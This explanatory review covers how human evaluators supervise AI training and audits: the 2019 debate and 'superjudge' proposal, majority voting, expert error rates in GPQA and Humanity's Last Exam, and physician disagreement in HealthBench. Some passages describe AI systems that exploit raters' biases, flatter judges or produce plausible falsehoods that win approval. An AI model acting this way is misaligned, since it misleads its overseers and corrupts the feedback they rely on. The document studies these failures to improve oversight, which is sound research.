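# How much expert evaluation AI oversight needs, and whether the skill can be trained

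## Why AI oversight depends on human evaluators, and the 2019 proposal to find or train better ones

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot judge reliably or cheaply without help. Some researchers call it "amplified oversight", the term used in *Human AI complementarity*. It is needed because AI development relies on human judgement. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use people's judgements of its answers to shape its behaviour. Checking whether the finished system is safe also requires human judgement. An evaluator is anyone who decides whether an AI's output is correct or good; researchers who run debate experiments say "judge", and labelling companies say "rater" or "labeller". Few people can evaluate a proof, a diagnosis or a large body of code well. How many such people oversight needs, how much of their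 time it takes, and whether more can be trained are partly empirical questions.

### How human judgements enter training and auditing

The dominant way of turning judgements into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. People rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
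2. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The rankings train a second model, the reward model, which can then score any output, including outputs nobody has looked at.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

The reward model makes the method practical because it generalises from the labels people have given (a label is one recorded judgement of one item) and produces far more scores than people could.

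The best-known early case, InstructGPT, used few labellers and a small amount of data. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The labellers wrote the answers they wanted for about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for about 33,000. They then preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this data to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences the model had absorbed were mostly those of their labellers and of the researchers themselves.

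Raters usually compare answers because picking the better of two is easier than writing a good one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses this to explain why preference data became the standard. Scores on a scale of 1 to 7 are easy to add up, but one rater's 5 may be another's 3. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams usually keep updating the preference data and reward models rather than running the pipeline once. The textbook also lists AI judges, models that grade other models' outputs, as a source of preferences that scales well but may pass on its own biases. People still have to choose the principles an AI judge applies and check whether its verdicts are good.

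Audits also depend on human judgement. CalMatters reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ AI evaluators and the other creating a registry of evaluators. These auditors work on behalf of the companies whose systems they examine, which creates conflicts of interest, and general-purpose systems are hard to audit. Both laws depend on someone being able to tell which evaluators are competent.

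### When the task exceeds the evaluator's knowledge

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives an example in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. They can still say which program they prefer, but their preference carries less information about which program works, and the training process cannot detect this.

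Random mistakes by raters would matter fairly little, since they tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but systematic mistakes do not. AISI lists many sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the risk as RLHF reinforcing behaviour that exploits human biases and blind spots.

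More evaluation by the same people does not show whether their judgements are sound. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) considered it "perilous" to grade a model with the workforce that had trained it. High marks would show that the model had fitted those people's judgements, but not whether the judgements captured what the researchers cared about. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that human approval no longer indicates correctness on hard tasks without clear criteria.

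Four separate factors are easily confused. The number of evaluators matters because different people make different mistakes. The number of judgements matters because a reward model needs data, and 40 people can supply a great many labels. The level of expertise matters wherever a layperson would miss the flaw. Finally, the cost of oversight depends heavily on whether an organisation has to find good evaluators or can train them. Spending on one of these factors can leave the others unchanged. For example, a hundred thousand labels from people who all overlook the same error will train a model to treat that error as acceptable.

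How expert an evaluator should be also depends on what the judgement is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. First, they may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, so they should be people who agree with the designers. OpenAI, for example, leaned towards rejecting InstructGPT applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Second, raters may supply evidence about some fact, so they should know the domain. Third, they may have a kind of authority as representatives of the public, in which case they should be a random or representative sample and expertise is irrelevant. Questions about expert evaluation arise mainly in the second role, where an output is right or wrong regardless of what the rater thinks of it.

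### Irving and Askell's proposal

The idea of studying the evaluators themselves goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI. They started from the plan of asking people very many questions about which actions or statements are better, and training AI systems on the answers. The plan fails if the answers are bad, and they gave several reasons to expect bad ones. People answer quickly and with biases. They also lack domain knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may take both medicine and law, and some questions need more specialities than any one person has. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, take more thinking than a person can do. A system trained on such answers might produce plausible falsehoods without any intent to deceive, because it might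 have no notion of truth apart from what people rate highly.

They proposed debate as a possible remedy. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska while the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has nothing to add and loses. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem, only to see that the reply resolved it. If the losing system was good at predicting which objections would work, its silence is also some evidence that no better objection existed.

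Debate rests on a hypothesis that Irving and Askell stated openly, that the best strategy, making the argument a human finds most convincing, yields true and useful answers. Whether it does depends on the judge. A judge who drops biases once someone points them out can reach conclusions beyond their unaided ability. A judge who enjoys having biases confirmed rewards the debater who flatters them, and training then produces better flatterers. Debate would therefore improve the verdicts of strong judges and worsen those of weak ones. From this they drew the threshold model, in which the method works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it.

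Irving and Askell called the threshold model only an intuition. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide. The threshold might also differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. This second possibility is a bigger problem for any plan to certify evaluators, because a judge who passed on one set of questions might be below the threshold on the next. Irving and Askell also did not claim to know which side of the threshold ordinary people are on. They expected the answer to vary with the type of question, the judges' training and the rules that bind the debaters.

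To find out, Irving and Askell proposed replacing the AI debaters with people, so that experiments could start before AI systems could argue well. Their own trials were informal, and they offered them as illustrations, not data. In one, two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest side won most of the time. However, a judge could ruin the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to list details of the picture, because people take time to invent lies and an AI system may not. In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson who followed the whole exchange misunderstood the question, which the honest expert did not notice, and picked the liar. Irving and Askell then let judges ask questions, and every judge of a second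 debate, on quantum computing, identified the honest side. Other groups have since run controlled experiments.

#### Superjudges

The paper's boldest suggestion is modelled on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Irving and Askell hoped a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges", people with whom debate would reliably lead to the truth. They set out seven questions the programme would have to answer.

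One question in the 2019 proposal is how well people judge debates by default, with no selection or training. The debaters in this case are not average, because once the judge is fixed, training finds debaters that either help that judge or exploit the judge's particular weaknesses. Another question is whether anyone can tell good judges from bad. Possible filters include comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or recognised experts. Ideally a filter would work without ground truth (the correct answer, known independently of the evaluator), but researchers need ground truth to learn whether the filter works.

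Irving and Askell's third question was whether skill carries over from one domain to another, and much of the case for superjudges depends on the answer. They distinguish knowledge of a field from skill at weighing arguments. They cite evidence that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, and that professional political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, but they leave open the possibility that the ability to evaluate an argument transfers where knowledge does not. If it does, a fairly small corps of trained judges could oversee work in many fields, with AI debaters supplying the facts. Otherwise, every field needs its own experts, and the fields with the fewest experts will limit how much work can be overseen.

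The 2019 proposal also lists possible ways to train judges, including practice, peer review, debiasing, formal instruction such as argument mapping (drawing out how premises support a conclusion), expert panels and tournaments. Its remaining questions are more about the setting than the judge: which kinds of question people answer best, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and how several judges should work together, whether by voting, discussing a case or reviewing one another.

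Every item on the list faces the same difficulty. Developers want debate for problems where nobody has the answer, since they can train directly on answers that exist. But without an answer, nobody can measure whether a judge was right. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not, then moving to harder, more value-laden ones. The later steps rely on extrapolation. They worried most that a method would pass an experiment even though it does not work. This could happen, for example, if human debaters lie badly, because of scruples or lack of practice, and so make the honest side look stronger than it would be against a trained AI system.

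They did see advantages over ordinary social science. An organisation that wants good judgements can train its judges, or drop those who do poorly if dropping them does not introduce bias. It can also give up on classes of question that people answer badly and train AI systems to express uncertainty there. A comparison between two forms of debate may also hold up better in future than a claim that either one works.

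Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a highly capable system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. At either end of these ranges, that is about a thousand judgements per person, or a few weeks' work if each takes several minutes. Nobody knew how many samples would be enough, and more samples mean less noise, so it seemed prudent to plan for many. Even the low estimate of the number of people is at least 25 times the workforce behind InstructGPT. Irving and Askell added that some of these people might need training, and that better judges might have their judgements count for more or take on a supervisory role.

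### What majority votes add, and what shared errors take away

If single evaluators fall short, the obvious recourse is to ask several and count votes. Irving and Askell mention in one sentence the classic result on this, the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose an odd number n of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

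C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k judges are right.

For 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the sum comes to 75.3%. For 101 such judges it is about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a panel of 11 is right 24.7% of the time and a panel of 101 about 2%. The theorem therefore has its own threshold at one half, below which adding judges makes the verdict less likely to be right. Close to one half, adding judges has little effect. A panel of 101 judges who are each right 51% of the time is right only about 58% of the time.

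Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. For example, 11 judges might still be right 60% of the time on average, but face two kinds of question. On three quarters of the questions, each judge is right 75% of the time. The remaining quarter contain a flaw that looks like a strength, and on those each judge is right only 15% of the time. The majority is then right on 96.6% of the ordinary questions and 0.3% of the misleading ones, or 72% overall. That is only slightly below the independent panel's 75.3%, but adding more judges cannot raise it above 75%, whereas the accuracy of an independent panel would approach 100%.

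Training a system against the panel makes this worse, because a system rewarded for winning votes does better by producing more misleading outputs. Once half of its outputs are misleading, a single judge is right 45% of the time, and no panel of any size can do better than 50%. A judge who sees the flaw would help, as would an aid that makes it visible to the other judges.

Voting helps in real labelling data, but less than the theorem predicts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had labellers choose the better of two summaries, a task on which guessing gives 50%. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. On comparisons that enough of them had labelled, taking the most common verdict of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Three independent judges, each 72% accurate, would have reached 81%. Shared errors may explain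 part of the gap, but the researchers' verdicts could also be wrong. The researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% after they had discussed the comparisons, which could mean that discussion corrected mistakes or merely that colleagues adopted the same opinion.

### The UK AI Security Institute's restatement

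Irving later worked at AISI, whose agenda includes several of the 2019 questions. According to the agenda, they matter when someone could in theory establish how good the model's output is, even if nobody can see it at once, and when the model is more expert at the task than its raters and any AI assistants they have. The questions for this setting include whether pooling several raters' judgements improves the training signal, and whether it helps to give confident judgements more weight. Confidence weighting works only if raters are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so one proposal is to give poorly calibrated raters less weight. Other questions are whether raters should discuss a case before judging it, how long they should take, and whether they ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it slavishly.

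In 2026, *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, widened the claim. It argues that human judgements enter at every stage, from curating training data to overseeing systems in use, and that researchers have examined the psychology of those judgements remarkably little. It names five bottlenecks in human supervision. The first four are that people's biases shift with context, their values are plural and contested, their attention and the amount they can get through are limited, and they are poor at counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened otherwise). The fifth, "expertise-limited verification", is that people can check only what they know enough to check, which creates the need for expert evaluators.

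Hiring specialists does not remove the other four. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a companion workshop paper, cites decades of research showing that an irrelevant third option can change people's choice between two others, and that an arbitrary starting number can pull their estimates towards it. The workshop's organisers argue that the same effects distort the feedback used in training, and that hardly anyone has applied this research to judgements of open-ended text. Specialists also tire, and there are fewer of them to share the work.

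Researchers disagree about how much improving evaluation can ultimately achieve. In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky thinks that present human institutions cannot align superhuman systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to the transcript that the LessWrong user gustaf published (2026). According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

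## Specialist exam questions in GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Specialist exam questions let researchers measure how often evaluators are right, because an expert writes each question with a single intended answer and other people can attempt it under controlled conditions. Two benchmarks (standard question sets for scoring AI models) also provide evidence about people. GPQA, from 2023, measures how far experts outperform capable people from outside the field. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, gives some idea of how many mistakes experts miss when they review quickly.

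### Experts and skilled outsiders on the same questions

David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA* in 2023. The name is short for graduate-level, "Google-proof" questions and answers. They hired 61 contractors who had PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry or were working towards them. The contractors wrote multiple-choice questions with four options, aiming for questions that others in their field would get right and outsiders would get wrong. Each question then went through four more steps:

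1. A second expert in the field answered it, read the writer's answer and explanation, and suggested changes.
2. The writer revised it.
3. Another expert in the field answered the revised version and commented on it.
4. Three non-experts tried to answer it.

The "non-experts" were contractors with the same level of training in a different field, so a physicist might face a question in organic chemistry. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants. They had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question and spent over half an hour on average. They could also earn bonuses, which gave them an incentive to try.

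On the full set of 546 questions, the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%. Guessing would give 25%, so part of each score is luck. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. This model is crude, since people can often rule out an option or two, but it suggests that the experts knew about 53% of the answers and that the non-experts, who were highly educated, found about 12% with half an hour of searching per question.

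Web search therefore did not close the gap. Anyone can look up the terms in a chemistry question, but it takes training to see which facts matter and how they combine. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts got wrong, so the 34% score comes from deliberately hard questions rather than a field's everyday ones. The gap was widest in chemistry, where experts scored 72% and non-experts 31%. The scores were 67% and 43% in biology, and 57% and about 33% in physics.

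Irving and Askell asked about transfer between domains. In GPQA, research training transferred poorly, at least for finding answers. GPQA did not test whether skill at weighing arguments transfers, because the non-experts were not given any arguments to weigh.

### How often the experts were wrong

The experts' 65% score reflects both their own mistakes and errors in the questions. To separate the two, Rein and colleagues looked at what the experts wrote after reading the official explanation. On about 9% of all questions, or roughly a quarter of those they had missed, the experts identified a clear mistake of their own. Counting these as correct raises their accuracy to 74%.

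The remaining 26% are harder to interpret. Some of those questions probably had wrong or ambiguous official answers. On others, the expert may have lacked the specific knowledge needed to tell who was right. The concessions are also imperfect evidence, since an expert who has just read a confident official explanation may concede too easily.

GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, gives a better estimate of individual error. Rein and colleagues kept a question only if most of the non-experts had failed it and either both experts had reached the writer's answer or the second had conceded a clear mistake. The original experts scored about 81% on this subset, but their answers had helped to select it. New PhD-holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 to answer the Diamond questions scored about 70%. A single specialist was therefore wrong about three times in ten, even on questions where several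 specialists had already agreed on an answer, and treating one expert's verdict as ground truth builds in that error rate.

### GPQA as a test bed for oversight

Rein and colleagues built GPQA mainly for research on scalable oversight. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed an experimental design called "sandwiching", in which non-experts use the oversight method being tested to supervise a model that knows more than they do. Experts who took no part then check whether the non-experts reached the right answers. GPQA provides baseline scores for both non-experts and experts. Non-experts score 34% alone, and a good oversight method should bring them close to the experts' level or beyond it.

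The benchmark is so small that, with one judge per Diamond question, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. An experiment of that size can detect only fairly large improvements.

Models have also overtaken the experts on GPQA. GPT-4 scored 39% in the original paper. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, removed GPQA Diamond from its composite index because models' scores had become too high for the test to separate them. Experimenters still have the answer key, so they can use the questions to study judges, for instance by having a strong model argue for a wrong answer. But the leading models can no longer be used with these questions for sandwiching in its original form, which needs a model weaker than the experts.

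### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a harder test. It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. Most have short exact answers, and about a quarter are multiple-choice.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes how the question set was built. Before submitting a question, contributors had to show that several leading models could not answer it. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers, together with reviewers they had trained, approved the final set from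 these candidates. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) trained the reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam*, gave them a scoring rubric, and expected them to spend three to five minutes on each question. Reviewers did not have to verify the question writer's worked solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In GPQA, by contrast, the experts had to answer each question themselves before they saw the official answer.

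Money was probably not the main constraint. At those speeds, reviewing each of the 13,000 questions one to three times takes between 650 and 3,250 hours. Having one more expert spend half an hour solving each of the 2,500 finalist questions would have added 1,250 hours. At about $95 an hour, roughly what GPQA's contractors earned on average, that would have cost about $119,000, less than a quarter of the prize fund. The organisers would also have had to find the right specialists, and the cost of doing so is harder to estimate.

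The difficulty check also tended to let errors through. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so nearly every such question passes, while most sound ones do not. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. The prizes made this worse by rewarding contributors for defeating the models. GPQA had a milder form of this problem, because outsiders also "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. But its writers earned more when other experts reached their answer, which discouraged bad questions.

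After releasing the benchmark, Phan and colleagues offered rewards to people who reported errors. They also recruited university students to solve a sample of the questions in full. When a student disagreed with the official answer, the organisers discussed the question with its author until everyone agreed. This check was much more demanding than a five-minute review, but it came late and covered only a sample.

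### The FutureHouse audit and the reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the audit used one of FutureHouse's own agents and independent specialists to check 321 text-only questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder used the more exact figure for contradicted answers, 29%, in its headline *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

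One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a handful of atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that published tables of the Earth's noble gases do not include oganesson, that theory predicts it is a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is "noble", given how reactive it should be. A reviewer with a chemistry degree could easily approve the question in five minutes, because the answer is clever and sounds right.

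Another question is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, and the question writer's explanation cites the relevant pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring the contents of an ampoule to be used immediately. They also found presentation slides online that could lead a reader to the one-hour answer, so web search could make an evaluator more confident in the mistake. To find the mistake, they had to read the standard itself and notice which container each rule covered.

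FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. The conflicts its audit found with published papers do not prove the answers wrong, since papers contain errors too. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent could catch mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

Phan and colleagues responded by commissioning further expert reviews and adding the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the benchmark, and with about 18% in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure for that sample rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to the one FutureHouse had used. They also argued that this level of disagreement is normal for expert material, and pointed to how often physicians disagree on complex health topics.

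Much of the dispute is therefore about how many reviewers must object before a question counts as flawed. About 7% of questions count as sound or flawed depending on the rule. Neither rule is clearly right, because a lone dissenter may have been careless or may be the only reviewer who knows the subfield. A majority vote guards against careless reviewers but also overrules a lone expert, a situation that may be common in narrow specialities.

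Even if the makers' lower estimate is right and 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and a model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors. A developer who trained a model on the same questions would reward it for repeating those errors.

These reviews are also the best evidence here that credentials alone do not make a review reliable. The original reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but other specialists who were asked to find errors in the same questions disputed a substantial share of those the first group had passed. The two groups differed in both incentive and procedure, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

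### Attempts to repair the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, its official answer and its worked solution separately. Several models then made eight attempts at each question, and the company's own experts weighed the evidence. Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed without changes.

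Where a flaw looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and another group chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. After two rounds of expert review, the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam, still had no answer the reviewers would vouch for, because the experts disagreed, a solution needed unusual assumptions, or nobody available knew enough. Zhai and colleagues published these questions and labelled each with the kind of specialist it would need.

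The share of HLE's answers that are wrong is lower than 73%, because Zhai and colleagues used a strict standard for passing a question unchanged, and their revisions also fixed ambiguous wording, missing assumptions and faulty notation. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. These gains are some evidence that the corrections were good, but not independent evidence, because the reviewers had used the models' answers to help find the errors. Alibaba also develops its own models and benefits when models score well.

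They found that the models' confidence was strongly associated with whether a question or its official answer contained an error. An organisation with few experts could use a signal like this to choose which items its experts check first, and leave the final decision to them.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced their own refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis describes it as 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, which the makers cleaned and refined with input from research communities. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its index. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on the original exam when it first appeared, and GPT-5 later scored 25%. Errors in an answer key matter more as scores rise, because a few wrong official answers barely affect the score of a model that fails nine questions in ten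 but may account for many of the apparent mistakes of one that fails only three in ten.

### Does answering a question measure the ability to judge an answer?

People who oversee AI systems usually have to judge whether a given answer is sound, often with its reasoning available, rather than answer the question themselves. This can be much easier. For example, checking that a number solves an equation takes less skill than solving the equation. GPQA's non-experts answered only 34% of the questions correctly, but they might therefore have done better at evaluating answers.

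A rough calculation gives non-experts' starting accuracy. Suppose a person checking a proposed answer judges it correctly when they know the answer and otherwise tosses a coin. With the shares of known answers estimated above, a GPQA non-expert would be correct 56% of the time and an expert about 77%. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of 11 such non-experts would be correct 66% of the time if their errors were independent, and matching one expert would take about 37 non-experts. In practice their errors would overlap because they would read many of the same web pages, so even 37 might not be enough.

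The calculation assumes that the proposed answer and its reasoning give the evaluator no useful information, which is too pessimistic if the reasoning is honest. After reading the question writer's explanation, GPQA's experts recognised their mistakes on about a quarter of the questions they had missed. Misleading reasoning could instead push a non-expert's accuracy below 50%, and adding more such people to the panel would then make its verdict worse.

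HLE's reviewers did have the task this objection calls for, since they saw both the answer and the author's explanation. They still approved many questions that other experts later disputed, which suggests that a worked answer does not make evaluation easy for someone with only a few minutes. The explanations may even have made some errors harder to see. The one for the ampoule question named the correct standard, so a reviewer who trusted the citation would have had no reason to read the standard itself.

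Exam scores also leave out part of an evaluator's job. HLE's organisers have an AI judge compare a model's final answer with the official one, so a model can score full marks with bad reasoning. They encouraged contributors to change a question if models reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. Ten of the 19 types of defect that Zhai and colleagues list concern the worked solution, such as circular arguments, missing assumptions and theorems applied where they do not hold. Evaluators of a mathematical proof have to catch these defects, and those who assess open-ended professional work may have no single correct answer to compare it with.

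The objection limits what the GPQA scores can show. They measure how well non-experts answer questions when working alone, and evaluating an answer can be easier or harder than that, depending on what the evaluator receives. Neither benchmark tested non-experts who had both plenty of time and a worked argument to read, which is the situation debate is meant to create.

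## Doctors and other professionals grading AI work

Unlike exam questions, most professional work has no answer key. Two competent doctors may advise the same patient differently, and two good lawyers will draft the same clause in different words. Researchers call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria that experts agree on, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. To grade fuzzy tasks, developers usually ask experts either to list what a good answer should contain or to pick the better of two pieces of work. Experts often disagree under both methods, so it is hard to say how accurate any one expert is, or how accurate an AI judge is when compared with them.

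### HealthBench and its physician-written criteria

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. The company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 conversations in which a model must reply to a patient or a clinician. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria such as facts the reply should include or jargon it should avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, then checks which criteria a reply meets.

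A physician writes the criteria once, and an AI judge can apply them to any number of replies. The scores mean little unless physicians agree on whether a reply meets a criterion and the AI judge applies the criteria as they would.

OpenAI collected data on both points for 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's own analysis found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and agreement in the same range between physicians and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight, while physicians compared with one another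 scored 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

Raw agreement can be high simply because one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates without looking at the case. HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two raters marking criteria at random at that rate would both say "met" in 0.77 × 0.77 = 59% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23 = 5%, so they would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36, a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance. This estimate is rough because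 it ignores differences between criteria. Low kappas are common in medicine, though. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials in which diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of 0.28.

#### Why the physicians disagreed

The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. OpenAI would therefore probably reduce disagreement very little by recruiting more uniform graders or adjusting for each one's strictness. Physicians who graded within their own specialty did not agree more often either, but that test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

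Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13% of cases without such gaps. They also disagreed on 13% of cases where the conversation was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. Writing fuller cases may therefore reduce disagreement more than hiring better doctors would. But these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

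Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but none of them graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who examined the same atypical sample twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Errors the rubric writers did not foresee

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians' questions. It has 525 cases, and its scoring adjusts for reply length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored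 43.7. Physicians can thus describe a better reply than they typically write, which is encouraging for oversight if their criteria capture what matters.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether rubrics detect clinical errors. They had a second model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, into each of a model's replies without seeing the rubric, then scored both versions against the rubric. A tie was the most common result on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical benchmark. Counting a tie as half a win, the rubric ranked the original above the corrupted version about 60% of the time on HealthBench and barely more often than chance on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in the HealthBench sample, so it has fewer chances to cover the altered fact.

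Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. All the reviewers considered dosage errors serious, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. In one of Farrow and colleagues' examples, a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score.

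With a rubric, physicians can apply their judgement to many more replies than they could read themselves, but the rubric misses mistakes they didn't predict, including ones they could have noticed when reading a reply. This also affects training, because developers have begun to use rubric scores as rewards, and training on those scores doesn't correct errors that the rubric doesn't penalise.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in a reply against web search results. The check flagged about 78% of the inserted errors in a sample where the rubric scores had tied. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies, and nobody had verified which of those flags were correct. An organisation using this check would still need experts to review a large share of the replies.

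### GDPval and the ceiling on measured accuracy

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and journalism. Each task requires a finished product, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. Contributors needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of those who applied to write tasks.

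OpenAI had other professionals from the same occupations grade work on 220 of the tasks. Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, then ranked the work and explained the ranking. The grading was meant to be blind, but style sometimes revealed which model had produced the work. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

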